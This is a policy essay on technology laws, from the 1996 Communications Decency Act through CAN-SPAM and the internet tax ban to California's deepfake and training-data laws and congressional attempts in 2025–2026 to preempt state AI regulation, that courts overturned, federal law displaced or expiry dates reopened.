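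Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), accepted that protecting children was a legitimate and important goal, but objected that the provisions also restricted adults' speech. In 1996 most people who posted online had no affordable way to learn their readers' ages, so the only safe course was to say less to everyone. Websites had a legal defense if they checked credit cards or adult identification numbers, but these checks were too expensive for most noncommercial speakers.

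The drafting made this worse, because Congress had not defined "indecent" or exempted material with serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Stevens gave the example of a parent who emails birth control information to a 17-year-old at college and could go to prison if people in the college town found the message offensive. He also thought parental control software was a promising alternative that Congress had barely examined. Two justices would have saved a small part of the act, covering adults who knowingly send such messages only to minors.

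The Court struck down only part of the 1996 law. The Communications Act of 1934, which that law amended, has a severability clause. The Court used it to delete the words "or indecent" from one provision while keeping the ban on sending minors obscene material, which the First Amendment does not protect. The clause also kept the ruling from affecting the rest of the act, including Section 230, which no one in the case had challenged. Section 230 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post and protects websites that remove material in good faith.

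Section 230 began as an alternative to the criminal penalties proposed by Senator James Exon. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wanted companies to police their own sites without fear of lawsuits, and the final act contained both approaches. The ruling left the immunity without most of the penalties, a combination Congress never voted for. Severability lets courts keep the valid parts of a law, even if Congress passed them as part of a compromise. Section 230 is still in force 29 years after the ruling, although lawsuits over it continue. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that Meta could not appeal a Section 230 loss until its trial court case had ended, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) reported.

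### A second attempt, and a third that worked

Congress tried again in October 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, written in response to the *Reno* opinion. The new law covered only commercial websites, defined the forbidden material as "harmful to minors", and exempted anything with serious value for them. A federal judge in Philadelphia still issued a temporary restraining order that November and a preliminary injunction in February 1999, so prosecutors never used the law.

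The case went to the Supreme Court twice. In 2004 the justices voted five to four to keep the injunction in place, because the government had not shown that filtering software would work less well than criminal penalties. Filters could also block foreign sites, which American prosecutors could hardly reach. After a trial, the judge made the injunction permanent in 2007. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in January 2009, after the government had spent ten years defending a law it never enforced.

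Texas succeeded with a similar aim. Its 2023 law requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. A judge blocked it the day before it was due to take effect, but an appeals court let the age checks go ahead, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld them by six votes to three. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny because it found that the law burdened adults only incidentally. It said the two federal laws were different because they banned speech outright and allowed age checks only as a defense to prosecution. The dissenters thought strict scrutiny should have applied, as it had in 2004.

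The narrower scope surely helped Texas, but checking a visitor's age online was also far easier in 2025 than in 1996, and the justices had changed. The Texas law would also have made the sites display health warnings about pornography, but the appeals court left that part blocked as compelled speech.

### A British copyright rule without the evidence

Courts also reverse technology laws unrelated to free speech. From October 1, 2014, British law let people make private copies of music, films and books they had bought, for example from a CD to a phone. Most people already did this, and many did not know it was illegal.

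EU copyright law, which then applied in Britain, allowed such an exception only if copyright owners received fair compensation. Several countries collect it through a levy on blank discs and devices. No compensation was required if the harm to owners was minimal, and the British government relied on this rule. It reasoned that shops already charged a little more for music because buyers expected to copy it, so owners would lose little or nothing.

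Three music organizations, including the Musicians' Union, asked the High Court to review the decision. In June 2015 Mr Justice Green rejected most of their arguments but agreed that the government's evidence was inadequate. Its research suggested that sellers might build some of the value of copying into the price, but did not show that the remaining harm was minimal. In July he quashed the regulations, less than ten months after they took effect.

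The judge said the government could gather better evidence or add a compensation scheme, without requiring a levy. The government did neither, so copying a CD at home became an infringement again. The court could quash the change because ministers had made it by regulation, using powers that an act had given them. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for weak evidence.

### France, before the president signs

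France's Constitutional Council can review a law after Parliament adopts it and before the president signs it. The president, the prime minister, the head of either chamber, or 60 members of one chamber can refer the law, and the Council normally has a month to decide. Provisions it rejects never come into force, so they are a borderline case of rapid reversal, closer to a veto than a repeal. They belong here because a court overturned what Parliament had adopted.

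In May 2020 the French Parliament adopted a law against online hate, named after its sponsor, Laetitia Avia. It would have given platforms 24 hours to remove clearly illegal hateful or sexual content after any user reported it, and one hour to remove terrorist content or child sexual abuse material after an order from the authorities. A group of senators referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which struck down most of it on June 18 in Decision 2020-801 DC.

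The Council objected to the one-hour rule because officials alone would decide what was illegal, and a platform could not get a judge's ruling before the hour ran out. It objected to the 24-hour rule because it concluded that platforms would take down whatever users reported, legal or not. A platform would have had to judge every report itself, including legally difficult ones, and would have faced a fine of up to €250,000 from its first failure to remove illegal content, but no such fine for removing too much. A few organizational measures survived, including an observatory of online hate.

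France's 2026 law banned children under 15 from social networks. Parliament adopted it on July 21, and the ban was to start on September 1 for new accounts and in January 2027 for existing ones. RTL's *Un revers politique pour Emmanuel Macron* (2026) describes the law as one of President Emmanuel Macron's flagship measures and notes that EU law limits national rules for platforms.

On August 14 the Council struck down the ban. It accepted the aim of protecting minors but found the ban too general, because it covered all platforms regardless of their features, content or risks and made no allowance for each child's situation, according to Xinhua's *Le Conseil constitutionnel français censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026). The ban would also have required every user, including adults, to prove their age, and Parliament had not specified how the checks would work or protect privacy.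 The government was already preparing a new text that day, according to Journal de l'Economie's *Réseaux sociaux pour les moins de 15 ans* (2026).

These objections are easier to answer than those to the Avia law. Parliament could list the risky features and write the privacy safeguards into the text, much as Congress tried to fix the faults identified in *Reno*. But Congress's second attempt shows that fixing the listed faults may not be enough.

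### California's election deepfakes

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes on September 17, 2024. AB 2839 let courts penalize people who distributed "materially deceptive" audio or video about candidates, election officials or voting equipment. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove similar material.

Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", had published a parody advertisement with an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice. He sued, and Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 on October 2. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and another content creator later joined the case. In August 2025 Mendez ruled for all three and explained his reasons in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

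Judge Mendez agreed that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that could harm a candidate and not fakes that could help one. Candidates and broadcasters could use deceptive material if they labeled it, while other speakers generally could not. Anyone who received a fake could sue for damages, even against a person who had merely reposted it, whereas defamation law gives a claim only to the person whose reputation suffered.

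The law allowed parody with a label, but the required text was so large that it would often have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that such a label would "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, because nobody can predict whether a given fake will hurt a candidate or please the candidate's supporters. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris video that had started the case.

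Severability did not help this time. The state offered to drop the label's size requirement, but a smaller label would still have applied to satire and not to fakes meant to deceive. Mendez suggested that narrower laws might stand, such as ones that target false statements about when, where or how to vote, target false speech that actually intimidates voters, or let only the injured candidates sue.

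Judge Mendez struck down AB 2655 in 2025 without ruling on free speech. Section 230 preempts state laws that conflict with it, and AB 2655 conflicted by requiring platforms to remove other people's posts. Mendez said the whole statute was preempted and no part was severable, Courthouse News reported. Section 230's immunity had earlier outlasted a law against harmful content that was struck down in 1997.

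Both rulings left the laws on the books. The order on AB 2839 protects the three named plaintiffs, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects X Corp., which owns the social network X, and the video site Rumble. California appealed, and its opponents filed Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026) in March. In September 2026 a federal judge in Montana also found that state's AI election law unconstitutional, ruling for a political committee accused of breaking it, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

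### Training data: an AI law that still stands

California's AB 2013 has done better in court so far. The law was enacted in September 2024, and since January 1, 2026 it has required generative AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and when the company collected it.

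xAI sued shortly before the deadline. It argued that the state was forcing it to speak, that the topics were too vague, and that disclosure would take its trade secrets without compensation. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

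The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The appeal concerns only the temporary order. The district court has paused the rest of the case, and the disclosure duty remains in effect.

OpenAI's published summary lists broad groups, such as public material, partners' data, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and xAI's is just as general. Neither summary appears to reveal a trade secret. Neither appears to help customers choose between the two companies either, though California defends the law partly as a way to compare products. Requiring more detail would increase both the benefit and the burden. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

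### What the fallen laws have in common

The courts almost never rejected a law's purpose. They accepted that children, voters and targets of hate need protection, and then found fault with the means. Several faults recur:

- **The law covered far more than the harm.** The 1996 act reached private emails, the French ban reached every social network, and AB 2839 reached parody.
- **A vague test came with a heavy penalty.** Speakers and platforms would have removed lawful material to be safe.
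- **The government could not show that it had weighed milder measures.** Filters sank the 1998 act in this way, and fact-checking and existing defamation law counted against AB 2839. Britain's mistake was similar, since ministers had not backed up their reason for refusing compensation.
- **A duty made platforms answer for other people's posts.** In the United States, that runs into Section 230.

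The laws that survived tended to regulate a business practice, such as product design, rather than content. California's SB 976, also from September 2024, fits this pattern. It limits the personalized feeds that platforms may show to minors without a parent's consent. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged the law, and in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left most of it standing in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025). The court held that whether a feed expresses anything depends on how each platform's algorithm works, so a trade group could not argue the point for all its members at once. It blocked one provision, which would have kept minors from seeing like counts by default, because that rule singled out a particular kind of content.

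Individual platforms then filed their own suits. Judge Edward Davila ruled that their algorithms were not protected expression and refused to pause enforcement during the appeal, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. Several Supreme Court justices have suggested that some algorithms may be protected, so the platforms could still defeat SB 976.

These features don't guarantee that a law will survive. The 1998 act was narrower than its predecessor, but courts still blocked it, and Minnesota's ban survived its first court test largely because xAI sued late. Judges also have some freedom to choose the level of scrutiny, which often decides the case. Careful drafting improves a law's chance of being reviewed under the more lenient standard.

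### Is a safety report compelled speech?

Laws on advanced AI, such as California's SB 53, mostly require companies to publish information about safety. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, so the level of scrutiny courts apply is as important for these laws as it was for deepfake laws.

The case against such duties draws on another California law, AB 587 of 2022, which required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. California described this as transparency, but in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, according to Midpage's summary of *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The state later settled and agreed not to enforce those reporting requirements. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press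 had warned that such mandates make some speech costlier or riskier to publish. At the Ninth Circuit hearing, Judge Anthony Johnstone asked whether the state could also make the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s opinion page explain its plans for ideological balance.

A mandatory AI safety report could raise the same worry as AB 587. A company that must describe the catastrophic risks of its product has to take a position on a question that experts dispute, and officials who dislike the answer can put pressure on the company. Letting the company choose its own words doesn't remove the problem, because AB 587 allowed that and still raised it.

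Defenders of disclosure reply that companies sell these systems, and that the law has long required sellers to state facts about their products. If every such duty faced strict scrutiny, food labels and financial filings would be in danger. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, usually opposes government control of speech but took the state's side in the training data case. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products, and that AI companies should not alone decide what the public learns.

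The central disagreement is whether safety information is a fact about a product or an opinion about the world, and a safety report usually contains both. The Ninth Circuit recently had to separate the two in a case about climate disclosure. In 2023, California passed laws requiring large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions and their financial risks from climate change. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) describes the dispute over whether this was compelled speech or [purely factual commercial disclosure]. In November 2026, the court let the state require reports on emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, but temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

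If judges applied that division to AI, a company's duty to report a security breach or its own test results would look fairly safe. A duty to publish an estimate of catastrophic risk, or to explain which risks the company finds acceptable, would be more vulnerable to challenge. The analogy to climate reporting is imperfect in a way that favors the AI laws, because a developer's risk assessment concerns its own product, while a climate risk report concerns what the weather and future regulation might do to a company's business. The training data case will not settle the matter, because AB 2013 requires facts about data and no judgments about danger.

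## Federal overrides of state law and temporary bans that lasted

Courts struck down California's election deepfake laws. Two decades earlier, the federal CAN-SPAM Act displaced the state's junk email law 84 days after the governor signed it. CAN-SPAM is still in force almost 23 years later. In 1998 Congress also imposed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, and that ban is now permanent. A federal override can therefore displace state rules quickly and then be very hard to reverse.

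### California's spam law

Spam made up more than half of all email for the first time in 2003, and senders were soon sending over thirteen billion messages a day, according to *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act* (Ford, 2005). California already let people ask an advertiser to take them off its list. SB 186, by state senator Kevin Murray, prohibited companies from sending advertising email from California or to a Californian address, starting January 1, 2004, unless the recipient had agreed to it or already did business with the company.

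Under the law, a recipient, an email provider or the attorney general could sue for actual damages, for $1,000 per message up to $1 million per incident, or for both, according to the California State Assembly's summary. Winning plaintiffs also recovered lawyers' fees. Companies whose products appeared in the messages were liable along with the senders, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *California bans spam, but law may be challenged* (2003). The bill passed the Assembly 71–7 and the Senate 29–8, according to Plural Policy's *SB 186* (2003), and Governor Gray Davis signed it on September 23. "There are no loopholes, no way of getting around it," Murray told reporters, according to Fox News.

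Congress preempted SB 186 with the CAN-SPAM Act, which President George W. Bush signed on December 16, 2003. The act took effect on January 1, 2004, the day SB 186 was due to start. It allows a company to email anyone until that person asks it to stop. It also displaces any state law that "expressly regulates" the sending of commercial email, so states cannot set stricter rules. Thirty-eight states had such laws by then.

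Recipients of spam lost the most under CAN-SPAM. Laws in 23 states had let individuals sue spammers, but the federal act does not, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Passes Antispam Legislation* (2003). Federal regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue under it. Individuals can still bring ordinary claims such as trespass, but they have to prove actual harm, which is difficult when their only loss is the time it takes to delete a message.

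The Senate had passed its version 97–0 in October, a month after Davis signed SB 186. Marketers who faced damages of $1,000 a message in California and other rules elsewhere had good reason to prefer a single, weaker federal standard. But the sponsors had been working on a federal spam bill for several years, so California's law probably affected the bill's timing more than its content.

### What the exception for deception left

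CAN-SPAM overrides state laws on commercial email, except to the extent that they prohibit "falsity or deception" in a message. How much state law survives depends on whether a small inaccuracy counts as falsity.

In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics* (2006), an Oklahoma company complained about eleven emails advertising cruises. The emails had errors in their technical headers, but each included a working way to unsubscribe and to contact the sender. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that CAN-SPAM's exception for state laws against deception covers legal wrongs like fraud, not immaterial mistakes, so Oklahoma's law could not be used to punish a bare error. In *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit took much the same view of a claim under Washington's law. James Gordon, who made a living by collecting spam and suing over it, objected that the senders' addresses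 did not clearly name the marketing company behind the emails. The court considered the addresses at most incomplete and held that CAN-SPAM preempted the claim.

California's courts have been more favorable to plaintiffs. A separate section of SB 186, 17529.5, banned forged headers and misleading subject lines, and in 2004 the legislature rewrote it to let recipients collect $1,000 a message. Snell & Wilmer's *California's Anti-Spam Statute* distinguishes this section from the great majority of state spam laws, which CAN-SPAM preempted. In *Hypertouch v. ValueClick* (2011), a state appeals court held that CAN-SPAM does not preempt the section, even though plaintiffs need not prove every element of fraud, such as having relied on the false statement.

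The exception is still producing new liability. In April 2025, in a case against Old Navy, Washington's Supreme Court decided that the state's spam law forbids any false or misleading subject line, including one that falsely says a sale is about to end. The penalty is $500 a message. The court ruled only on the state law's meaning and did not decide whether CAN-SPAM allows that reading.

California never repealed the rest of SB 186. Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) still contains the $1,000 damages section, but nobody can use it against advertisers whose emails are honest.

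### A three-year ban on taxing internet access

In October 1998, Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act as part of a large spending law. The act barred states and cities from taxing internet access and from imposing taxes that single out online commerce. States that already taxed internet access could continue under a grandfather clause. The ban was to last three years.

| Signed | New expiry date | Other changes |
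|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | October 2001 | – |
| November 2001 | November 1, 2003 | None |
| December 2004 | November 1, 2007 | Extended the ban to DSL, which some states taxed as a phone service |
| October 2007 | November 1, 2014 | Revised the definition of internet access |
| December 2014 | October 1, 2015 | None |
| December 2015 | October 1, 2016 | None |
| February 2016 | None: permanent | Ended the grandfather clause in 2020 |

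The table leaves out a few extensions in 2014 and 2015 that lasted weeks or months. Taxgirl's *Congress Makes Internet Access Tax Ban Permanent* (2016) counts eight extensions in all.

Congress missed two of these deadlines. The ban lapsed for five weeks in 2001 and again from November 2003 to December 2004. The second lapse happened because several senators, including Lamar Alexander, a former governor of Tennessee, thought the proposed renewal would cost states too much. A state that passed a tax in those 13 months would have risked having to refund the money if Congress renewed the ban retroactively, and the 2004 law did make it retroactive to the day it had expired.

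The opponents had serious arguments, which Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2015) lists as lost state revenue, unequal treatment of similar services, and intrusion on states' control of their own taxes. Mazerov (2016), in a presentation to state legislators, estimated that a permanent ban would cost the six states still taxing access about $500 million a year. Another 39 states and the District of Columbia would permanently give up the chance to raise about $6.5 billion.

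Opponents of the ban on internet access taxes lost each time it came up for renewal. Letting it expire would have allowed a new tax on nearly every household's internet bill, and few members of Congress wanted to be blamed for that. Renewal cost the federal government almost nothing, since the forgone revenue belonged to the states. Most states had never collected the tax, so their governors couldn't point to schools that had closed for lack of it. The few states that already taxed internet access kept that revenue until 2020 under a grandfather clause, which weakened the opposition where it would have been strongest.

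By 2014 the main obstacle to making the ban on internet access taxes permanent had become some senators' insistence on pairing it with a bill letting states collect sales tax from out-of-state online shops. Short extensions preserved their leverage until Congress made the ban permanent in a trade law, without the sales tax bill.

### Do preemption clauses last?

These two provisions suggest a general argument that federal overrides of state law stay in place once passed. Removing one takes a new federal statute, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. Companies build their systems around the single federal rule and would fight to keep it. Nobody is left to defend the displaced state laws, because nobody benefits from them any more. If this is right, states should expect any authority they lose to Congress to be lost permanently.

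Federal overrides of state law are about as hard to repeal as any other federal statute, and large majorities do sometimes form to change them. In 2018 Congress narrowed one such override, Section 230, with a law usually called FOSTA, after courts had dismissed trafficking victims' suits against the classified-ads site Backpage. FOSTA lets states prosecute websites for conduct that would break the federal sex trafficking laws, and lets more victims sue. The House passed it 388–25 and the Senate 97–2. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the Senate vote because it thought the new liability too risky. But FOSTA came 22 years after Section 230 and left the rest of the immunity in place, so it is weak evidence that overrides are fragile in their early years.

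Companies build around a federal rule. Mailing software now adds an unsubscribe link automatically, and a change to opt-in would invalidate many marketing lists. But companies don't always keep defending the rule. The Internet Association, whose members included Google and Facebook, at first opposed the change to Section 230, then endorsed a revised version in November 2017, when the subject had become very uncomfortable for its members.

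The claim that state laws lose their defenders when Congress displaces them is the weakest. The states kept their defenders, though they usually lost. State attorneys general began asking for an exception to Section 230 in 2013, and state tax officials fought the internet tax ban for 18 years.

Courts can also narrow a federal override of state law without Congress passing a new law. A California appeals court did this with the CAN-SPAM Act. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents whose sons had died in a car crash sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because their claim concerned the app's design and not anything users had posted.

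### The cybersecurity law that expired

The argument also assumes that the override is permanent. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. The act also overrides state laws that restrict such sharing, but Congress set it to expire after ten years.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) expired on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began. On November 12, Congress renewed it to January 30, 2026, after which it lapsed again for a few days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). A spending law that President Trump signed on February 3 renewed it to the end of September 2026, retroactive to the first expiry (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026).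 A further stopgap extended it to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026), when it will lapse a third time unless Congress renews it again.

Almost nobody involved wants the information sharing law to end. The Trump administration supports extending it without changes, and a House committee voted unanimously to extend it until 2035. In November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill, arguing that AI now lets attackers exploit software flaws at machine speed (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the bill includes the renewal, but the Senate version does not.

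The obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee. Paul will support a long renewal only with an amendment that would stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had been offering it for more than two years. Paul was also one of the two senators who voted against the 2018 change to Section 230, which passed easily. He has been able to hold off a bipartisan majority on the cybersecurity law for over a year because a law with an expiry date needs a vote to survive, and a committee chair can prevent that vote.

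The damage so far looks modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share.

### When an expiry date reopens a law

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argues that it is almost certainly easier to block a repeal than to pass a new law. Supporters of a permanent law therefore only have to block repeal each year, while supporters of a temporary law must pass it again whenever it expires. Opponents of a short-lived law have little reason to attack it before then, since they can wait and oppose its renewal. If the term is ten years, affected groups tend to treat the law as permanent until it is close to expiring.

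Opponents of a temporary law sometimes get it repealed before it expires. Congress passed the first federal bankruptcy law in 1800, set to last five years, and repealed it after three amid anger that it favored merchants over farmers.

Gersen found that temporary laws are normally neither renewed automatically nor left to expire automatically. Congress kept extending a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it barely changed whom employers hired. It let a ten-year ban on some assault weapons expire in 2004 after gun-rights lobbying in an election year. Congress extended the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 law that widened surveillance powers, for three months and debated them intensely before renewing most of them in March 2006.

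Routine renewal seems most likely when the beneficiaries are organized or numerous and the cost falls on someone with no vote on renewal. The hiring credit fits this pattern, as does the internet tax ban, whose cost fell on state treasuries. Lawmakers seriously reconsider a law only when organized opponents object to the law itself, as they did with the weapons ban and the PATRIOT Act. Lawmakers can also use the deadline as leverage for something else and barely discuss the law's merits, as happened with the cybersecurity law and, in 2014 and 2015, with the internet tax ban.

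Supporters of sunset clauses argue that a deadline makes legislators consider what they have learned since the first vote, but Kysar (2011) found that sunsets tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The ban on internet access taxes is a partial exception, because Congress used the 2004 and 2007 deadlines to update its definitions to match current technology. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Jones and Quandt found that state sunset laws work best where the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. The threat was weak for the tax ban, since few people believed after 2004 that Congress would let states tax internet access.

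Gersen also notes that a temporary law may be easier to pass because opponents give up less. The states that accepted a three-year ban in 1998 may have thought they were making this smaller concession. By November 2003, Senator Frank Lautenberg was calling the ban a "supposedly temporary law". The three-year and ten-year bans on state AI laws that members of Congress have proposed could also last longer than planned, because an expiry date only sets when Congress will next fight over the ban.

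### A pause on the research itself

The internet tax ban restricted governments, but governments have also paused work on a technology itself. On October 17, 2014, the US government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function studies, which make a pathogen better at causing disease. *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), from NIH, the government's medical research agency, cites a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories as the reason. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It initially halted 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

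The pause on federal funding for gain-of-function research had no expiry date. It was to last while the government worked out how to weigh the risks and benefits of the research, and it ended on December 19, 2017, when the health department published a framework for doing so. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) described the framework as a condition for lifting the pause. An independent panel now had to assess a proposal's safety, benefits and ethics before the department decided whether to pay for it. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some experts who welcomed the change thought it left important questions open, such as how scientists should publish dangerous findings.

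The pause in research funding lasted 38 months, about as long as the original tax ban was supposed to, and then ended. Internet users and providers gained from the tax ban and wanted it renewed, whereas the people most affected by the research pause were virologists who wanted their grants back. Everyone else gained a slightly lower chance of a laboratory accident, which few people lobby for. The legal form also mattered because the government was deciding how to spend its own money, so it could start and stop the pause without a vote in Congress. Laboratories with private or foreign funding could continue throughout.

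In May 2025 President Trump restarted the pause just as easily by ordering agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the White House had written a stricter policy for reviewing it.

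## The attempts to override state AI laws, 2025–2026

Since 2025, members of Congress have tried several times to displace state AI laws the way the CAN-SPAM Act displaced California's spam law. None of their bills had become law as of early December 2026, so the attempts are failed enactments rather than reversals. They still bear on how long state laws will last, because the proposed terms have changed a great deal. The first bill would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years without putting a federal rule in their place, while one of the newest proposals would leave stricter state laws alone.

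### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill of 2025. The House version would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could still have applied general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The House version would have imposed no federal duties on AI companies in return.

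The House passed the bill on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214, so one yes voter switching to no would have defeated it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said in June that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority as long as each provision affects federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state AI laws affects neither, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. He first tied it to a $42 billion program for extending broadband, and then to a new $500 million fund. States could have kept enforcing their AI laws only by giving up the money.

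Many state Republicans still objected, including 17 governors. So did Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. On June 29 Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said nearly any useful law would fail that test, and Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

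The question was less settled than the vote margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly going to fail, and its supporters were trying again by November.

### The defense bill

This time Republicans wanted to use the defense bill that Congress passes every year. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in mid-November that they were circulating new language. Trump and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, both supported the idea.

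MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* reports that more than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress to oppose the plan. Unions, faith leaders and whistleblowers also sent letters. On December 2, 2025, Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for the measure.

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that the sponsors failed because they had twice tried to ban state AI laws without offering a meaningful federal standard, which united opponents who agree on little else, from the Trump ally Steve Bannon to Senator Bernie Sanders. That explanation seems right, because every serious bill since then has included federal duties for AI companies.

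### Executive Order 14365

Nine days after Scalise gave up, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order told federal agencies to use powers they already had. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance by arguing that they interfere with interstate commerce. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list could lose some of their remaining broadband money. It also told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants.

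The order also asked the FCC and the FTC to look for ways federal rules might already displace state ones, and asked White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The bill was to leave in place state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI.

Each of these tools depends on the courts or Congress. The task force has to persuade judges, and its interstate commerce argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork whose costs fell mostly on farmers in other states. An agency can generally attach only those conditions to a grant that Congress has authorized. The FCC's authority covers communications networks, and a court might well doubt that it extends to AI models.

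The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit against Colorado's original AI Act, but the order seems to have deterred few other states. Six months later, states were increasingly passing AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase such laws, and it has contested every federal move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order may have had more effect than the list of new laws suggests, because nobody can count the bills that cautious legislators never introduced.

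### A three-year ban in exchange for federal duties

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, meaning anything a developer does before releasing a model. States would have kept their general laws, ordinary court-made liability rules and laws on how people use AI.

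In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They would have had to report serious safety incidents to the federal AI testing center within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines would have run up to $1 million a day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The companies would also have had to hire federally licensed auditors, called independent verification organizations, to check them every six months.

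Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) note in *US Federal* that these duties borrow heavily from the laws California and New York had passed for frontier developers, and that the audit duties most closely resemble those in an Illinois bill. They add that the reporting and audit duties would expire after three years, as the ban would.

On frontier safety, the draft would have replaced state laws with much the same duties at the federal level. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" those laws, but the text does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

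The draft would also have displaced California's AB 2013, the training data law that xAI has so far failed to stop in court, and part of a California law on watermarking AI content. It offered less in return for these laws. Its closest counterpart to AB 2013 was a pilot program to design a template for documenting models.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. His group had already bought advertisements against the idea in Trahan's home state. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, also objected, calling preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

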